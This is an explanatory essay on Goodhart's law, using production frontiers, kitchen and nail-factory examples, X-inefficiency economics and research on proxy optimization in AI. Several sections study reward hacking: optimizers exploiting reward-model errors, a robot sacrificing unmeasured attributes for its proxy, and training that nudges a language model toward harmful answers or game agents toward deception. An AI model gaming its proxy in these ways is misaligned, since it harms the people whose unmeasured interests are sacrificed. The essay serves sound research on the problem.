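# Optimizing a proxy from inside the production possibility frontier and on it

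## What does it mean to be inside the production possibility frontier, or on it?

The production possibility frontier, a standard idea from introductory economics, is the line that marks the limit of what an economy can produce with the labor, land and machinery it has. OpenStax's textbook chapter *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices* illustrates it with healthcare and education. A society on the frontier can have more education only by giving up some healthcare. A society inside the frontier is using its resources badly and could have more of both.

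The same picture applies to a problem in designing AI systems, and incentives more generally. People usually cannot write down everything they want, so they give an optimizer (a learning algorithm, a factory manager, a school) a simpler measure to increase. Increasing this measure tends to improve matters at first, but often makes them worse if taken far enough. One possible explanation is that the optimizer starts inside the frontier, where it can increase the measure without sacrificing anything else people want, and ends up on the frontier, where any further increase requires such a sacrifice.

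### A kitchen with eight hours

For example, a kitchen might have 480 minutes of cooking time a day. The features of its output that people care about, called *attributes*, are the number of meals and the quality of each one. The *true value* is what people want overall, counting all the attributes. In this example, it is the number of meals times their quality, so 60 meals of quality 2 have a true value of 120.

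But the owner pays the cooks by the number of meals. That number is the *proxy*, the measure the optimizer is told to raise. Quality matters to the diners but doesn't affect the cooks' pay, so it is an *omitted attribute*.

A proxy can also fall short without leaving out any particular attribute. It may estimate the whole true value with some error, as a restaurant critic's score might. Many proxies for language models are of this sort, including *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. It is easy to say what a missing attribute competes with for resources, but much harder to say this about an error.

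Now for the limit on what the kitchen can do. Say that every meal takes 4 minutes whatever its quality, and that quality Q takes a further Q² minutes, so that each step up in quality costs more than the one before. Then n meals of quality Q need n(4 + Q²) minutes, and the kitchen can manage any combination for which

C(n, Q) = n(4 + Q²) − 480 ≤ 0.

These combinations make up the *feasible set*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the feasible states of a whole world in the same form, C(s) ≤ 0. Here s gives the level of every attribute, and C is a continuous function that rises with each of them.

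When C(s) is below 0, there is *slack*. Fifteen meals of quality 4 take 300 minutes, so C is −180 and the cooks have three hours to spare. They could make nine more meals of the same quality, or make the same fifteen better. Either would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that raises at least one attribute and lowers none. When C(s) equals 0, no Pareto improvement is possible, because raising any attribute without lowering another would push C above 0. These states form the *frontier*. For this kitchen, they include 24 meals of quality 4, 60 meals of quality 2, and even 120 meals that nobody would want to eat, at quality 0.

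The frontier can move. OpenStax points out that a society can get more of everything either by ending waste or by pushing the frontier outward with more resources and better technology. If a new oven cut the basic time per meal from 4 minutes to 2, then 60 meals of quality 2 would take 360 minutes instead of 480, and a kitchen that had no slack would have two hours of it.

### Goodhart's law and the familiar curve

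In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more common version today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more tend to score higher, but students with a strong enough incentive to score well may cheat, which raises their scores without increasing their knowledge.

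People often illustrate the law with a curve that plots the true value against how hard the optimizer has pushed on the proxy. The proxy rises throughout. The true value rises with it at first (*co-movement*), peaks at a *turning point*, and then falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes the pattern that earlier researchers found in language models. Performance at first grew with the square root of the model's statistical distance from its original behavior, then stalled or declined beyond a certain distance.

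Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that sample several answers from a model and use a proxy to choose among them. They proved that for a broad class of these methods the true reward can change direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Karwowski and colleagues saw true reward drop in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments. The rise and fall is therefore common enough to need explaining, but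 a correct explanation cannot imply that it always happens.

### The claim

One explanation for why true value rises and then falls is that the optimizer starts inside the frontier. There, it can raise the proxy without reducing the omitted attributes, so true value rises too. Once it reaches the frontier, it can raise the proxy further only by reducing something else, and at some point the loss outweighs the gain and true value falls.

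The discussion under John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* gives a compact example. People want the sum of two attributes, x + y, but use x alone as the proxy. Resources keep x² + y² below 1, so the feasible states form a disc. Raising x helps throughout the interior but can lower the sum at the edge. One argument for this in the discussion is that without the interior, it would be hard to see why anyone had taken x for a good proxy. Wentworth's own argument is about where systems start, and he expects most real ones to start at the edge.

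There are rival explanations. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

- selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score;
- extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds;
- intervening on the system breaks the causal link between measure and goal;
- other agents, with goals of their own, game the measure.

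Running out of slack would count as an extreme condition, because the proxy relates to the true value differently inside the frontier than on it. But noise alone can make the true value rise and then fall, without any shared resource. The essay *When is Goodhart Catastrophic* treats the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, mild selection on the proxy raises the expected true value, but extreme selection returns it to where it began, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a related contrast, in which limited capability produces valuable outcomes and extreme capability produces catastrophic ones. This happens because a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information.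 A rise and fall is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a system has reached a frontier.

### Three events that are easy to confuse

Reaching the frontier and passing the peak of the true value are separate events. The disc version of the claim, in which trouble starts at the edge, is slightly inaccurate because it treats them as one. Reaching the proxy's maximum is a third event, and it usually happens much later.

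The kitchen example illustrates all three. Suppose the cooks start with 15 meals of quality 4. They add meals of the same quality until they run out of spare minutes, then make more meals by taking less care over each one.

| Meals (proxy) | Quality | Minutes used | True value | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 300 | 60 | Start, with slack |
| 24 | 4 | 480 | 96 | Frontier reached |
| 60 | 2 | 480 | 120 | True value peaks |
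| 96 | 1 | 480 | 96 | |
| 120 | 0 | 480 | 0 | Proxy at its maximum |

The kitchen reaches the frontier at 24 meals, but the true value keeps rising until 60 meals. Using up slack accounts for 36 points of the 60-point gain, and trading quality for quantity after that accounts for the other 24. The trade raises the true value because the cooks were taking more care than the diners' preferences justified. Wentworth makes the same point about a nail factory with a perfectionist culture, where pushing for a higher count may help even if the factory has no slack.

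In economics, *productive efficiency* means being anywhere on the frontier, and *allocative efficiency* means being at the point on it that society most wants (OpenStax). Every Pareto improvement raises the true value, but so do some changes that aren't Pareto improvements, such as going from 24 very good meals to 60 decent ones.

The starting mix determines how soon true value begins to fall after the kitchen reaches the frontier. If the same cooks had started with meals of quality 1, they would have reached the frontier at 96 meals with a true value of 96, and every further meal would have lowered that value. So the claim has a strict form, in which true value begins to fall as soon as the slack runs out, and a looser form, in which it falls somewhere on the frontier but may keep rising there first. The kitchen that starts at quality 4 fits only the looser form.

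### On the frontier for which attributes?

When one participant in the discussion of *Constructing Goodhart* assumed that a system was close to Pareto-optimal, someone replied, "pareto optimal with respect to what?" The same question applies to every statement about slack.

Suppose the cooks in the kitchen with 15 meals of quality 4 spend their three spare hours teaching an apprentice. The kitchen is well inside the frontier if we count only the number and quality of meals, but it may be on the frontier if we also count training, because any further meal would take time from the teaching. An owner who sees three idle hours and starts paying by the meal will think that the kitchen gave up nothing to make the extra nine meals. Whether the true value went up depends on how much the apprentice's training was worth.

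*X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency* (Button and Weyman-Jones, 1994) raises this difficulty about efficiency in general: one can always argue that a producer only looks inefficient because the observer has misunderstood what it is trying to maximize. If we always accepted that argument, nothing would count as slack. But it is still a good reason to ask what an apparently idle resource is doing before counting it as slack.

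A state on the frontier for a short list of attributes stays on the frontier when more attributes are added, as an appendix to *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) proves. To beat that state on the longer list, another state must at least match it on every attribute of the short list, and only exact ties do so. Adding even one attribute can also put a state that was inside the frontier onto it.

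The share of solutions that are Pareto-optimal can rise quickly as objectives are added. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated random test problems with ten yes-or-no choices each, which makes 1,024 possible solutions, and counted how many were Pareto-optimal. The share was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty. A coin-tossing argument explains most of this increase. If m objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random solutions is better than the other on all of them is 1/2^(m−1), which is one in two for two objectives, one in 64 for seven and about one in 524,000 for twenty.

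The percentages should not be applied to kitchens or chatbots, because the objectives in these problems were close to independent, whereas things that people value often go together. A badly organized kitchen, for example, may be slow, wasteful and unpleasant to work in. When objectives are positively correlated, one state is more likely to beat another on all of them. But the direction of the effect holds generally, and it makes slack harder to establish than it looks. The claim about rise and fall concerns slack across all the attributes in the true value, so an observer who checks only two or three of them can find plenty of slack in a system that has none.

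## Why would a system start with slack, and when does it start without any?

How much slack a system has depends largely on how much work people have already put into improving it. If someone picked a factory's settings at random, the factory can probably make more nails and better ones at the same time. If managers have spent years adjusting those settings, they may have to choose between more nails and better ones. Wentworth develops this contrast in *Constructing Goodhart* and concludes that most real systems start at or near the frontier. That conclusion depends on how quickly people adopt improvements that require no tradeoff, a question economists have argued about since the 1960s.

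### The nail factory

Wentworth was responding to Scott Garrabrant, who with David Manheim distinguished the four kinds of Goodhart effect listed earlier. Garrabrant had asked for a model in which optimizing for something close to what you want leaves you worse off than not optimizing at all. Such a model is harder to find than it might seem. If the proxy is the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the highest scores tend to go to options with both good luck and high true value, so pushing the proxy as far as possible is still the best choice. Even the very large errors discussed in the previous section only bring the expected true value back to where it began. Optimization does net harm only if raising the proxy damages something else.

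Wentworth's example is the old story about Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Wentworth draws the factory as a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The network starts with inputs, such as the number of machines and the shape of the mold, and ends with the economic value of the nails. The number of nails, their size and their strength are in between, and these three attributes are enough to determine the value.

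Suppose the planners use the number of nails as their proxy. This works well for decisions about machines, because an extra machine affects the value only by changing the number of nails. It works less well for decisions about the mold, because a smaller mold produces more nails but also changes their size. In general, a proxy is safe if every path from the inputs to the value passes through it. If some paths bypass it, for instance through size or strength, an optimizer may raise the proxy while doing damage along those paths.

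Optimizing a proxy can also improve attributes the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose a nail factory is judged by the number of nails it makes, and someone chose the size of its mold at random. The mold is as likely to be too large as too small. If it is too large, the factory is making giant, useless nails, and shrinking the mold improves both their number and their size. This is why Wentworth expects no Goodhart effect at first in a randomly set system. Changes that raise the proxy help the other attributes about as often as they harm them, so on average the proxy improves without making those attributes worse.

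An invented example shows why this cannot last. A hundred factories each have enough wire for 12,000 centimeters of nails a day, and the most useful nail is 6 centimeters long. Their molds range evenly from 0 to 12 centimeters, so 50 of the molds are too long. A factory with a 12-centimeter mold makes 1,000 oversized nails a day and could make 2,000 good ones by halving the mold's length. A factory with a 3-centimeter mold already makes 4,000 nails that are too short, and shortening its mold would make them worse.

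The first small cut in mold length improves the size of the nails in half the factories and worsens it in the other half. Once every factory has shortened its mold by a quarter, the molds range from 0 to 9 centimeters and only a third are still too long. Once every factory has cut its mold to half its original length, none are too long. The planners have then used up the slack by pursuing the proxy, and every further gain in the number of nails makes them less useful.

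The factory with the 12-centimeter mold uses all its wire and leaves nothing idle, but it still has slack because of a bad setting. The slack in the kitchen example was easy to see because it was three idle hours.

The even odds are an assumption, though. If the random molds had ranged from 0 to 8 centimeters, three quarters of them would have been too short, and increasing the number of nails would have made their size worse more often than better. A random start makes slack likely only if the settings that are bad for the proxy are often bad for the other attributes too.

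### Why a working factory may have no slack

Wentworth argues that most systems start from a point that people have already partly optimized. Real factories, for example, do not choose their molds at random. People have not found the best possible point, where any change would be harmful whatever the proxy, but he expects them to have reached the frontier.

His reasoning is about how organizations make decisions. Managers track a few key performance indicators, such as the number, size and strength of the nails. If a change obviously improves one of these and has no downside, everyone agrees to it. When a change helps one indicator but hurts another, agreement is harder. The sales department wants more nails, the quality department wants better ones, and they argue until they reach a compromise that probably isn't the best one. People are good at improving the part of a system they are in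 charge of, but bad at settling trade-offs between distant parts. Eventually the organization has made all the uncontested improvements, and any further change involves a contested trade-off.

If planners now tell the factory to maximize the number of nails, the nails have to get smaller or weaker, though the true value may still rise for a while, as it did in the kitchen.

The weak point is the premise that people quickly adopt any change without a downside. Wentworth calls it "the generalized efficient markets hypothesis, on super-easy mode", meaning that easy gains rarely remain available for long because someone takes them. This is plausible, but he supports it with reasoning about how offices work rather than with data.

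### Improvements that firms left unused

In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), the economist Harvey Leibenstein collected a good deal of evidence against this premise. He argued that firms usually get much less out of their workers and machines than they could, a shortfall economists call *X-inefficiency*.

Much of his evidence came from advisers whom the International Labor Organization sent to factories in seven countries, including India, Burma and Israel. The advisers rearranged machines, changed working methods and reduced waste, generally without new capital. Costs per unit often fell by more than 25%. Output per worker doubled at a Burmese workshop that molded brake shoes for trains and rose by 75% at an Israeli refrigerator plant. Results were similar in Britain, a richer country, where productivity rose by an average of 53% in about 600 consulting jobs whose effects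 could be measured. The firms earned back about twice what they had paid in fees.

Wentworth claims only that people adopt *obvious* improvements, so large gains that managers may not have known about do not refute him. But some of Leibenstein's cases involve improvements that managers had already seen working. When ILO staff returned to some Indian and Pakistani plants after a year or more, they found managers had gone back to the old methods. Other managers had watched a new technique succeed in one part of a plant and never tried it in the rest. In American copper mines, electric locomotives cut costs by 67%. Mines first used them in the mid-1920s, but by 1940 fewer than a third of the locomotives in use were electric.

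Leibenstein's main explanation was motivation. Managers who face little competition can make a comfortable living without looking for savings, and often do. The essay *Why do firms choose to be inefficient* similarly concludes that inefficiency is real and mostly results from managers' choices.

Leibenstein admitted that his cases might not be typical, and that some of them involved extra resources as well as better organization. Later researchers studied whole industries. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, reviewed a selection of more than 200 such studies and put the average firm about 20% short of its frontier. The gap tended to shrink when competition increased. On a scale where 1 is the frontier, the efficiency of Spanish banks rose from 0.53 in 1985 to 0.79 in 1995 as the government deregulated them, and that of Greek banks rose from 0.62 in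 1993 to 0.90 in 2005 under similar pressure.

Frantz is a long-standing supporter of the theory, and the scores depend on how researchers estimate the frontier. Still, the pattern suggests a reasonable amendment to Wentworth's premise. Competition pushes firms toward the frontier, but firms that face little of it can stay well inside for decades. A new target with money attached may give them the motivation they lacked. In that case, even a long-established organization could have a period in which the proxy and the true value rise together.

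Leibenstein also compared the gains from reaching the frontier with the gains from moving along it. Economists had estimated how much countries lost because monopolies and tariffs steered resources to the wrong uses. Most of the estimates were well below 1% of national income, far smaller than the savings in the ILO factories. These figures don't contradict Wentworth's picture, in which the free gains are gone and the trade-offs are badly settled, though they may look like the reverse of it. The national estimates concern prices across a whole economy, the ILO figures concern costs in selected factories, and neither measures whether a factory has struck a good balance between the number of its nails and their size.

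### Waste, or something nobody counted?

George Stigler attacked the idea of X-inefficiency in 1976. Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023), in *Waste*, quote him as saying that in standard theory a producer is always at a production frontier, which may be higher or lower than other producers' frontiers. If one farmer harvests more than another from similar land, the first may simply know more. The second is then doing as well as possible with less knowledge, and knowledge is costly to acquire. Stigler accepted that people make mistakes, but thought that waste would not be a useful concept until economists had a theory of error. Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, summarized part of this critique as the claim that X-efficiency is an illusion and the real issue is ignorance.

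Economists on Stigler's side also argue that people who seem inefficient may be maximizing something other than output, such as leisure (Mefford, 2017, *X-efficiency*). On this view, a nail factory whose workers take long breaks resembles the kitchen that was training an apprentice, with rest as the attribute that nobody counted.

Leibenstein wrote that when competition is light, many people choose less effort, less pressure and better relations with colleagues over higher output. If the true value includes these things, then at least some of what he called inefficiency was an omitted attribute that the firm was already providing.

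This objection weakens some of his evidence more than the rest. When British firms began to pay workers by results, output per worker rose by between 7.5% and 291%, with about half the cases between 43% and 76%. The obvious explanation is that people worked harder. They may have been glad to give up some ease for the extra pay, but we cannot assume that the extra output required no sacrifice.

The length of the working day is a much better example of real slack. Experiments during and after the First World War found that cutting the day from, say, ten hours to eight often increased total output. Since workers gained leisure while employers gained output, uncounted leisure cannot explain why firms had kept the longer day. Firms had missed an improvement that would have benefited both sides, and it took unions and legislation to bring about the change.

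Rearranging a factory is a less clear case. It need not make anyone on the factory floor work harder, but it takes managers' attention. The ILO teams noticed that many senior managers were more interested in sales and finance than in running the plant, and arguably their attention was well used there. Still, the attention needed seems small next to the benefit. In one year, three Pakistani textile mills saved about 20 times what the entire ILO mission had cost.

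Whether rest competes with output also depends on how much rest workers already get. *Shirking or Productive Schmoozing* (1988) used time diaries from household surveys in 1975 and 1981 to study how relaxing at work affected earnings. More time spent relaxing raised earnings for workers with very short breaks but had no effect on the average worker's earnings, which suggests that it added nothing to the average worker's output. Ten more minutes of rest could therefore be a Pareto improvement in a workplace that allows almost none, but could reduce output in one that already allows plenty. Earnings are only an indirect measure of output, but this difference is what we would expect if only the workers with very short breaks had slack.

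More studies of the usual kind are unlikely to settle the dispute. *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz* (Frantz, 2012) counts over 100 studies between 1997 and 2011 that were consistent with X-inefficiency. Frantz agreed with another economist that Stigler had offered no evidence against it, but acknowledged that a committed opponent could explain all of the studies away. A study that compares a bank's loans with its staff and buildings will not show whether a slower bank is a more pleasant place to work. *The xistence of definitional economics* (Freedman, 2002) describes Stigler and Leibenstein as largely talking at cross purposes about definitions.

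When judging a proxy, whether a system starts with slack depends on what the true value includes. Long breaks are slack if only the factory owner's profit counts, unless they help people work. But if the workers' well-being counts too, cutting the breaks is a trade-off from the start. Suppose an hour of rest is worth $10 to a worker, and the nails the worker could make in that hour would add $8 of value. Abolishing the break raises the number of nails but lowers the true value by $2, with no initial period in which both improve.

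### Where learning systems start

We can also ask what people have already optimized a machine learning system for, and which attributes that covers. The figures for banks measure distance from a frontier, but the answers below are arguments based on how engineers build these systems.

**A randomly initialized policy** is the closest match to the random mold. A *policy* is the rule a learning agent uses to choose its actions, and engineers often start with one whose internal numbers are random. A delivery robot with such a policy would waste battery and time and bump into things. Learning to travel in a straight line could reduce all three problems. Trade-offs would appear later, for example when the robot could save another minute only by passing close to pedestrians.

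Random behavior is worse for some attributes than for others. A robot that twitches in place delivers no parcels, but it is also unlikely to run anyone over. Its safety may already be close to the maximum, and learning to deliver parcels would add some risk from the start. Random starts therefore tend to leave a lot of slack among attributes that require competence, such as speed and efficient battery use, and less where doing nothing is already safe. A later section covers how the geometry of random policies affects true reward.

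A pretrained language model has plenty of slack on the attributes users care about, because its developers optimized it heavily for a different purpose, predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Lists of questions are common in documents, so if someone asks the model a question, it may continue with several more. Further training can make its responses more relevant, more accurate and clearer all at once.

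If we also count how well the model predicts ordinary text, there is much less slack. Training has pushed its predictions close to the best it can achieve, so a large change in its behavior will probably make them worse. The stray questions are a little like the long breaks at the nail factory. They come from a habit that helps with prediction, even though they look like waste to someone who wants an answer. Few users want text prediction for its own sake, so for most purposes the model does have slack.

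**A model already tuned on several measures** resembles Wentworth's factory with its performance indicators. Here there is a short mathematical argument for expecting no slack. Suppose that developers give each of k attributes a positive weight and maximize the weighted sum

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ.

If tuning maximizes the sum of k attributes, no feasible change can raise one of them without lowering another, because such a change would increase the sum. The model is therefore on the frontier for those k attributes. By the result in the previous section, it is also on the frontier for any longer list that includes them, except when there are exact ties. So tuning a model on helpfulness, accuracy and brevity could in principle use up its slack for everything people value, including attributes nobody measured.

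The argument assumes that training reaches the maximum and that developers measure the attributes themselves. Either assumption may fail in practice. Developers usually stop training before the maximum, and a better training method might find improvements that the old one missed. If developers estimate helpfulness with a reward model, training may lead to answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The model could then have the highest possible score and still have slack in the attributes people care about, because different answers would be more helpful without being less accurate or less brief.

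## What happens to the omitted attributes while there is slack?

When there is slack, an optimizer can raise the proxy without lowering anything else, but it may not do so. Suppose again that the cooks are making 15 meals of quality 4, with three hours to spare, when the owner starts paying them by the meal. They could respond in several ways.

| What the cooks do | Meals (proxy) | Quality | Minutes used | True value |
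|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 15 | 4 | 300 | 60 |
| Rush every meal and go home early | 16 | 1 | 80 | 16 |
| Make more meals of the same quality | 24 | 4 | 480 | 96 |
| Start earlier, in time for the morning market | 16 | 5 | 464 | 80 |

All three changes increase the number of meals and fit within the 480 minutes. Rushing ruins the food, even though the cooks have plenty of time. Making more meals of the same kind leaves quality unchanged. Only the early start raises quality, because the market has better ingredients in the morning. The true value rises most when quality stays the same, so the owner can't tell from a rise in the true value whether the omitted attribute has improved.

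### A robot with an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a general model of this problem with the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 introduced earlier. A person values L attributes, each of which adds to the true value U but uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot then changes the world gradually.

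The robot can pass only through feasible states, and it must eventually push the proxy as high as the constraint allows. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the route, so the robot can raise or lower the omitted attributes along the way.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its true value to people is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. When the designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

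In a simpler version with invented starting numbers, the designers reward only ad revenue. The system starts with ad revenue at 1, engagement quality at 1, diversity at 5 and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 76, so C is −24. The true value is 14.

### With no other restrictions, the robot can do harm at once

The robot could begin by raising ad revenue by 0.01 and cutting diversity by 1. This would raise the proxy but lower the true value from 14 to 13.01. The squares would then add up to about 67, leaving the system with more slack than it started with, because the robot would use almost none of the shared resource it freed by cutting diversity.

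Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 3 generalizes this argument. Suppose the robot raises one proxy attribute at a rate of ε while lowering an omitted attribute at a rate of 1/ε. However briefly the person lets it run, the true value falls if ε is small enough. A person guarding against the worst case should therefore switch the robot off immediately, and so gains nothing from it. The argument holds from any starting point, so having slack does not prevent this loss.

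This is a worst case, and few real systems would destroy diversity for almost no gain. In a milder case, a delivery robot might drive across a flower bed to save one second, even if it has plenty of time. Its proxy neither rewards nor penalizes damage to the flowers.

An optimizer can miss a joint improvement even when both attributes count toward its reward. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping them under a length limit. Their method raised average accuracy by about one percentage point, to 66.7%, and made answers 19% shorter, so the original model had slack in both accuracy and brevity. When they trained the same model on the same rewards with three other methods, answers became shorter still, but accuracy fell to around 60%. Those methods may have struck a different balance between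 accuracy and length, but shortening the original model's answers did not require losing accuracy, since one method had improved both.

### An efficient robot leaves the omitted attributes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found their worst case unsatisfying, so they added an assumption that the robot does not waste resources. It may still cut diversity, but only to gain ad revenue. They call a state s *efficiently reachable* from the starting state if it is feasible and there is no better-behaved alternative. Such an alternative would be a feasible state that

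- scores at least as well on the proxy,
- keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting level, and
- keeps at least one attribute strictly closer.

An efficient robot therefore never raises an omitted attribute. Suppose it raised diversity from 5 to 6. Moving diversity back to 5 would use less of the resource, leave ad revenue unchanged and bring the system closer to where it started, so the state with diversity at 6 is not efficiently reachable.

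An efficient robot also doesn't lower an omitted attribute while there is slack. It can do so only on the frontier, where C(s) = 0. Suppose diversity had fallen to 4 and C(s) was still below 0. Because C is continuous, the robot could raise diversity slightly without breaking the constraint. Ad revenue would stay the same and diversity would be closer to its starting level, so the state with diversity at 4 is not efficiently reachable either.

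The second argument also covers the proxy attributes. If the robot had lowered one of them while slack remained, restoring part of the loss would raise the proxy and bring the system closer to its start. So as long as there is slack, an efficient robot lowers no attribute, and any change it makes is a Pareto improvement that must raise the true value. But the omitted attributes stay where they began, so the whole gain comes from the proxy attributes.

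In the example, the robot can raise ad revenue from 1 to 5 before the squares add up to 100. The true value rises from 14 to 18, entirely because of ad revenue. To raise ad revenue to 6, the robot would have to cut another attribute, for instance diversity from 5 to about 3.7. Whether a trade like this lowers the true value depends on how much each attribute adds per unit of the resource it uses.

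Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must permanently keep the omitted attributes at their starting levels. The designers can then choose a proxy that equals the true value in every state the robot visits, so raising the proxy cannot do harm. An efficient robot behaves the same way until the slack runs out, but after that it may lower the omitted attributes to raise the proxy.

Efficiency is a strong assumption, because it requires the robot to avoid disturbing things that its proxy doesn't mention. It may roughly hold when change takes effort. Cooks who would have to learn new recipes to change the quality of their meals will probably keep the old recipes and make more meals. When carelessness saves effort, as it does for the cooks who go home early, there is less reason to expect efficiency.

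The model also covers only proxies that omit some attributes entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be too simple. If the designers gave diversity even a small weight, an efficient robot would sometimes have a reason to increase diversity.

### When one change affects several attributes

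An efficient robot never improves an omitted attribute in this model because the robot can adjust each attribute separately, and each improvement uses resources. Useful side effects are common in practice because real optimizers usually adjust settings, such as the size of a mold or the weights of a neural network, and one setting can affect many attributes. In *Constructing Goodhart*, for example, shrinking an oversized mold improved both the number and the size of the nails.

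A short formula gives the size of these side effects. Suppose that the proxy p and an omitted attribute aₖ both depend on n settings. The *gradient* of p, written ∇p, lists how much p rises for a small increase in each setting, and ∇aₖ does the same for the attribute. If the optimizer changes the settings by h times ∇p, then for small h

change in aₖ ≈ h (∇p · ∇aₖ).

The dot means multiplying the two lists' matching entries and adding the results. *GRACE* (2026), a paper about choosing training data for language models, derives the equivalent formula for two training losses and shows that the error shrinks with the square of the step size.

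Suppose a nail factory has two settings. An extra hour of weekly maintenance adds 3 boxes of nails a day and raises the nails' strength by 0.2 points. Running the machines one notch faster adds 1 box a day and lowers strength by 0.4 points. The gradients are (3, 1) for boxes and (0.2, −0.4) for strength, and their dot product is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. With h = 0.1, the factory adds 0.3 hours of maintenance and 0.1 notches of speed. It makes one more box a day, and strength rises by 0.02 points.

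The number of nails and their strength both improve at first because repairing the badly maintained machines helps with both. Once more maintenance makes no difference, the gradients of the two attributes become (0, 1) and (0, −0.4). Their dot product is −0.4, so optimizing for the number of nails now makes the nails weaker.

The formula also shows that an omitted attribute can fall even while there is slack. The dot product is positive when the angle between the two gradients is less than 90°, zero at 90° and negative beyond that. But if the settings can move freely, some direction raises both the proxy and the omitted attribute whenever the angle is less than 180°, such as the direction halfway between the two gradients. So when the angle is between 90° and 180°, there is slack, but following the proxy's gradient lowers the attribute.

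If the gradients of the proxy and the omitted attribute have equal length and are 120° apart, a step along the proxy's gradient that raises the proxy by 1 lowers the omitted attribute by 0.5. A step of the same length in the direction halfway between the gradients would raise both by 0.5, but the proxy alone gives an optimizer no reason to choose it.

### Which way do attributes pull in practice?

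In experiments on language models, optimizing a proxy has sometimes improved the omitted attributes and sometimes made them worse. Fang and colleagues trained a model to be helpful and harmless. The gradients for the two goals were less than 90° apart for most of training, and both rewards rose. The goals conflicted only late in training, and only in some versions of the method. Neither attribute was omitted, since both counted toward the reward. But because the angle was below 90° for most of training, a small step along the helpfulness gradient alone would have raised harmlessness too during that time.

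Training on one attribute for a long time can have worse results. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares models trained only for helpfulness or only for safety with models trained for both. The paper reports that the single-purpose models scored highest on the attribute they were trained for and poorly on the other. Because the comparison is with other trained models, the omitted attribute may have fallen or just improved less.

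The reward models that supply the proxy already contain some of this mixture. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, identified neurons that promote helpfulness or harmlessness. Neurons that promoted one often suppressed the other, but a substantial fraction contributed to both.

An optimizer can also help one omitted attribute while harming another. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steered game-playing agents toward or away from particular behaviors. Killing, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, but killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions. If the proxy is a low number of killings, optimizing it may therefore reduce stealing and power-seeking but increase deception.

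### Do unrelated attributes stay still?

Many attributes have no obvious connection to the proxy. If their gradients point in random directions, the first steps of optimization will hardly affect them. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that the cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the unit vector in the other direction. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n and the first coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size.

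With 10,000 settings, the typical cosine is 0.01, so if the gradients are equally long, an unrelated attribute changes by about 1% as much as the proxy and is as likely to rise as to fall. The combined effect of 100 such attributes, valued equally and independent of one another, would typically be about 10% of the proxy's gain. So an optimizer with many settings could behave much like the efficient robot at first, with nearly all of the change in true value coming from the proxy attributes.

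Real attributes are not this independent, however. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model with about 14 billion parameters. The omitted attribute was how strongly the model preferred harmful answers to acceptable ones on questions unrelated to its new training data. Nadaf measured the angle between the gradient of this preference and the first step of training on several kinds of text.

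For a random step, the cosine was typically around 0.00001, as the formula predicts for a model of this size. For steps based on real text, it was about 0.02, thousands of times larger. On average, these steps pushed the model toward harmful answers. Training on insecure code had this effect, and training on ordinary, harmless chat had a slightly larger one. Nadaf did not establish why.

A cosine of 0.02 is still small. A step of the same length aimed directly at the preference would change it about 50 times as much. It is therefore reasonable to say that this attribute barely moves at first, but it does not move at random. Questions on which the first step predicted a larger shift toward harmful answers tended to show a larger shift during training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80.

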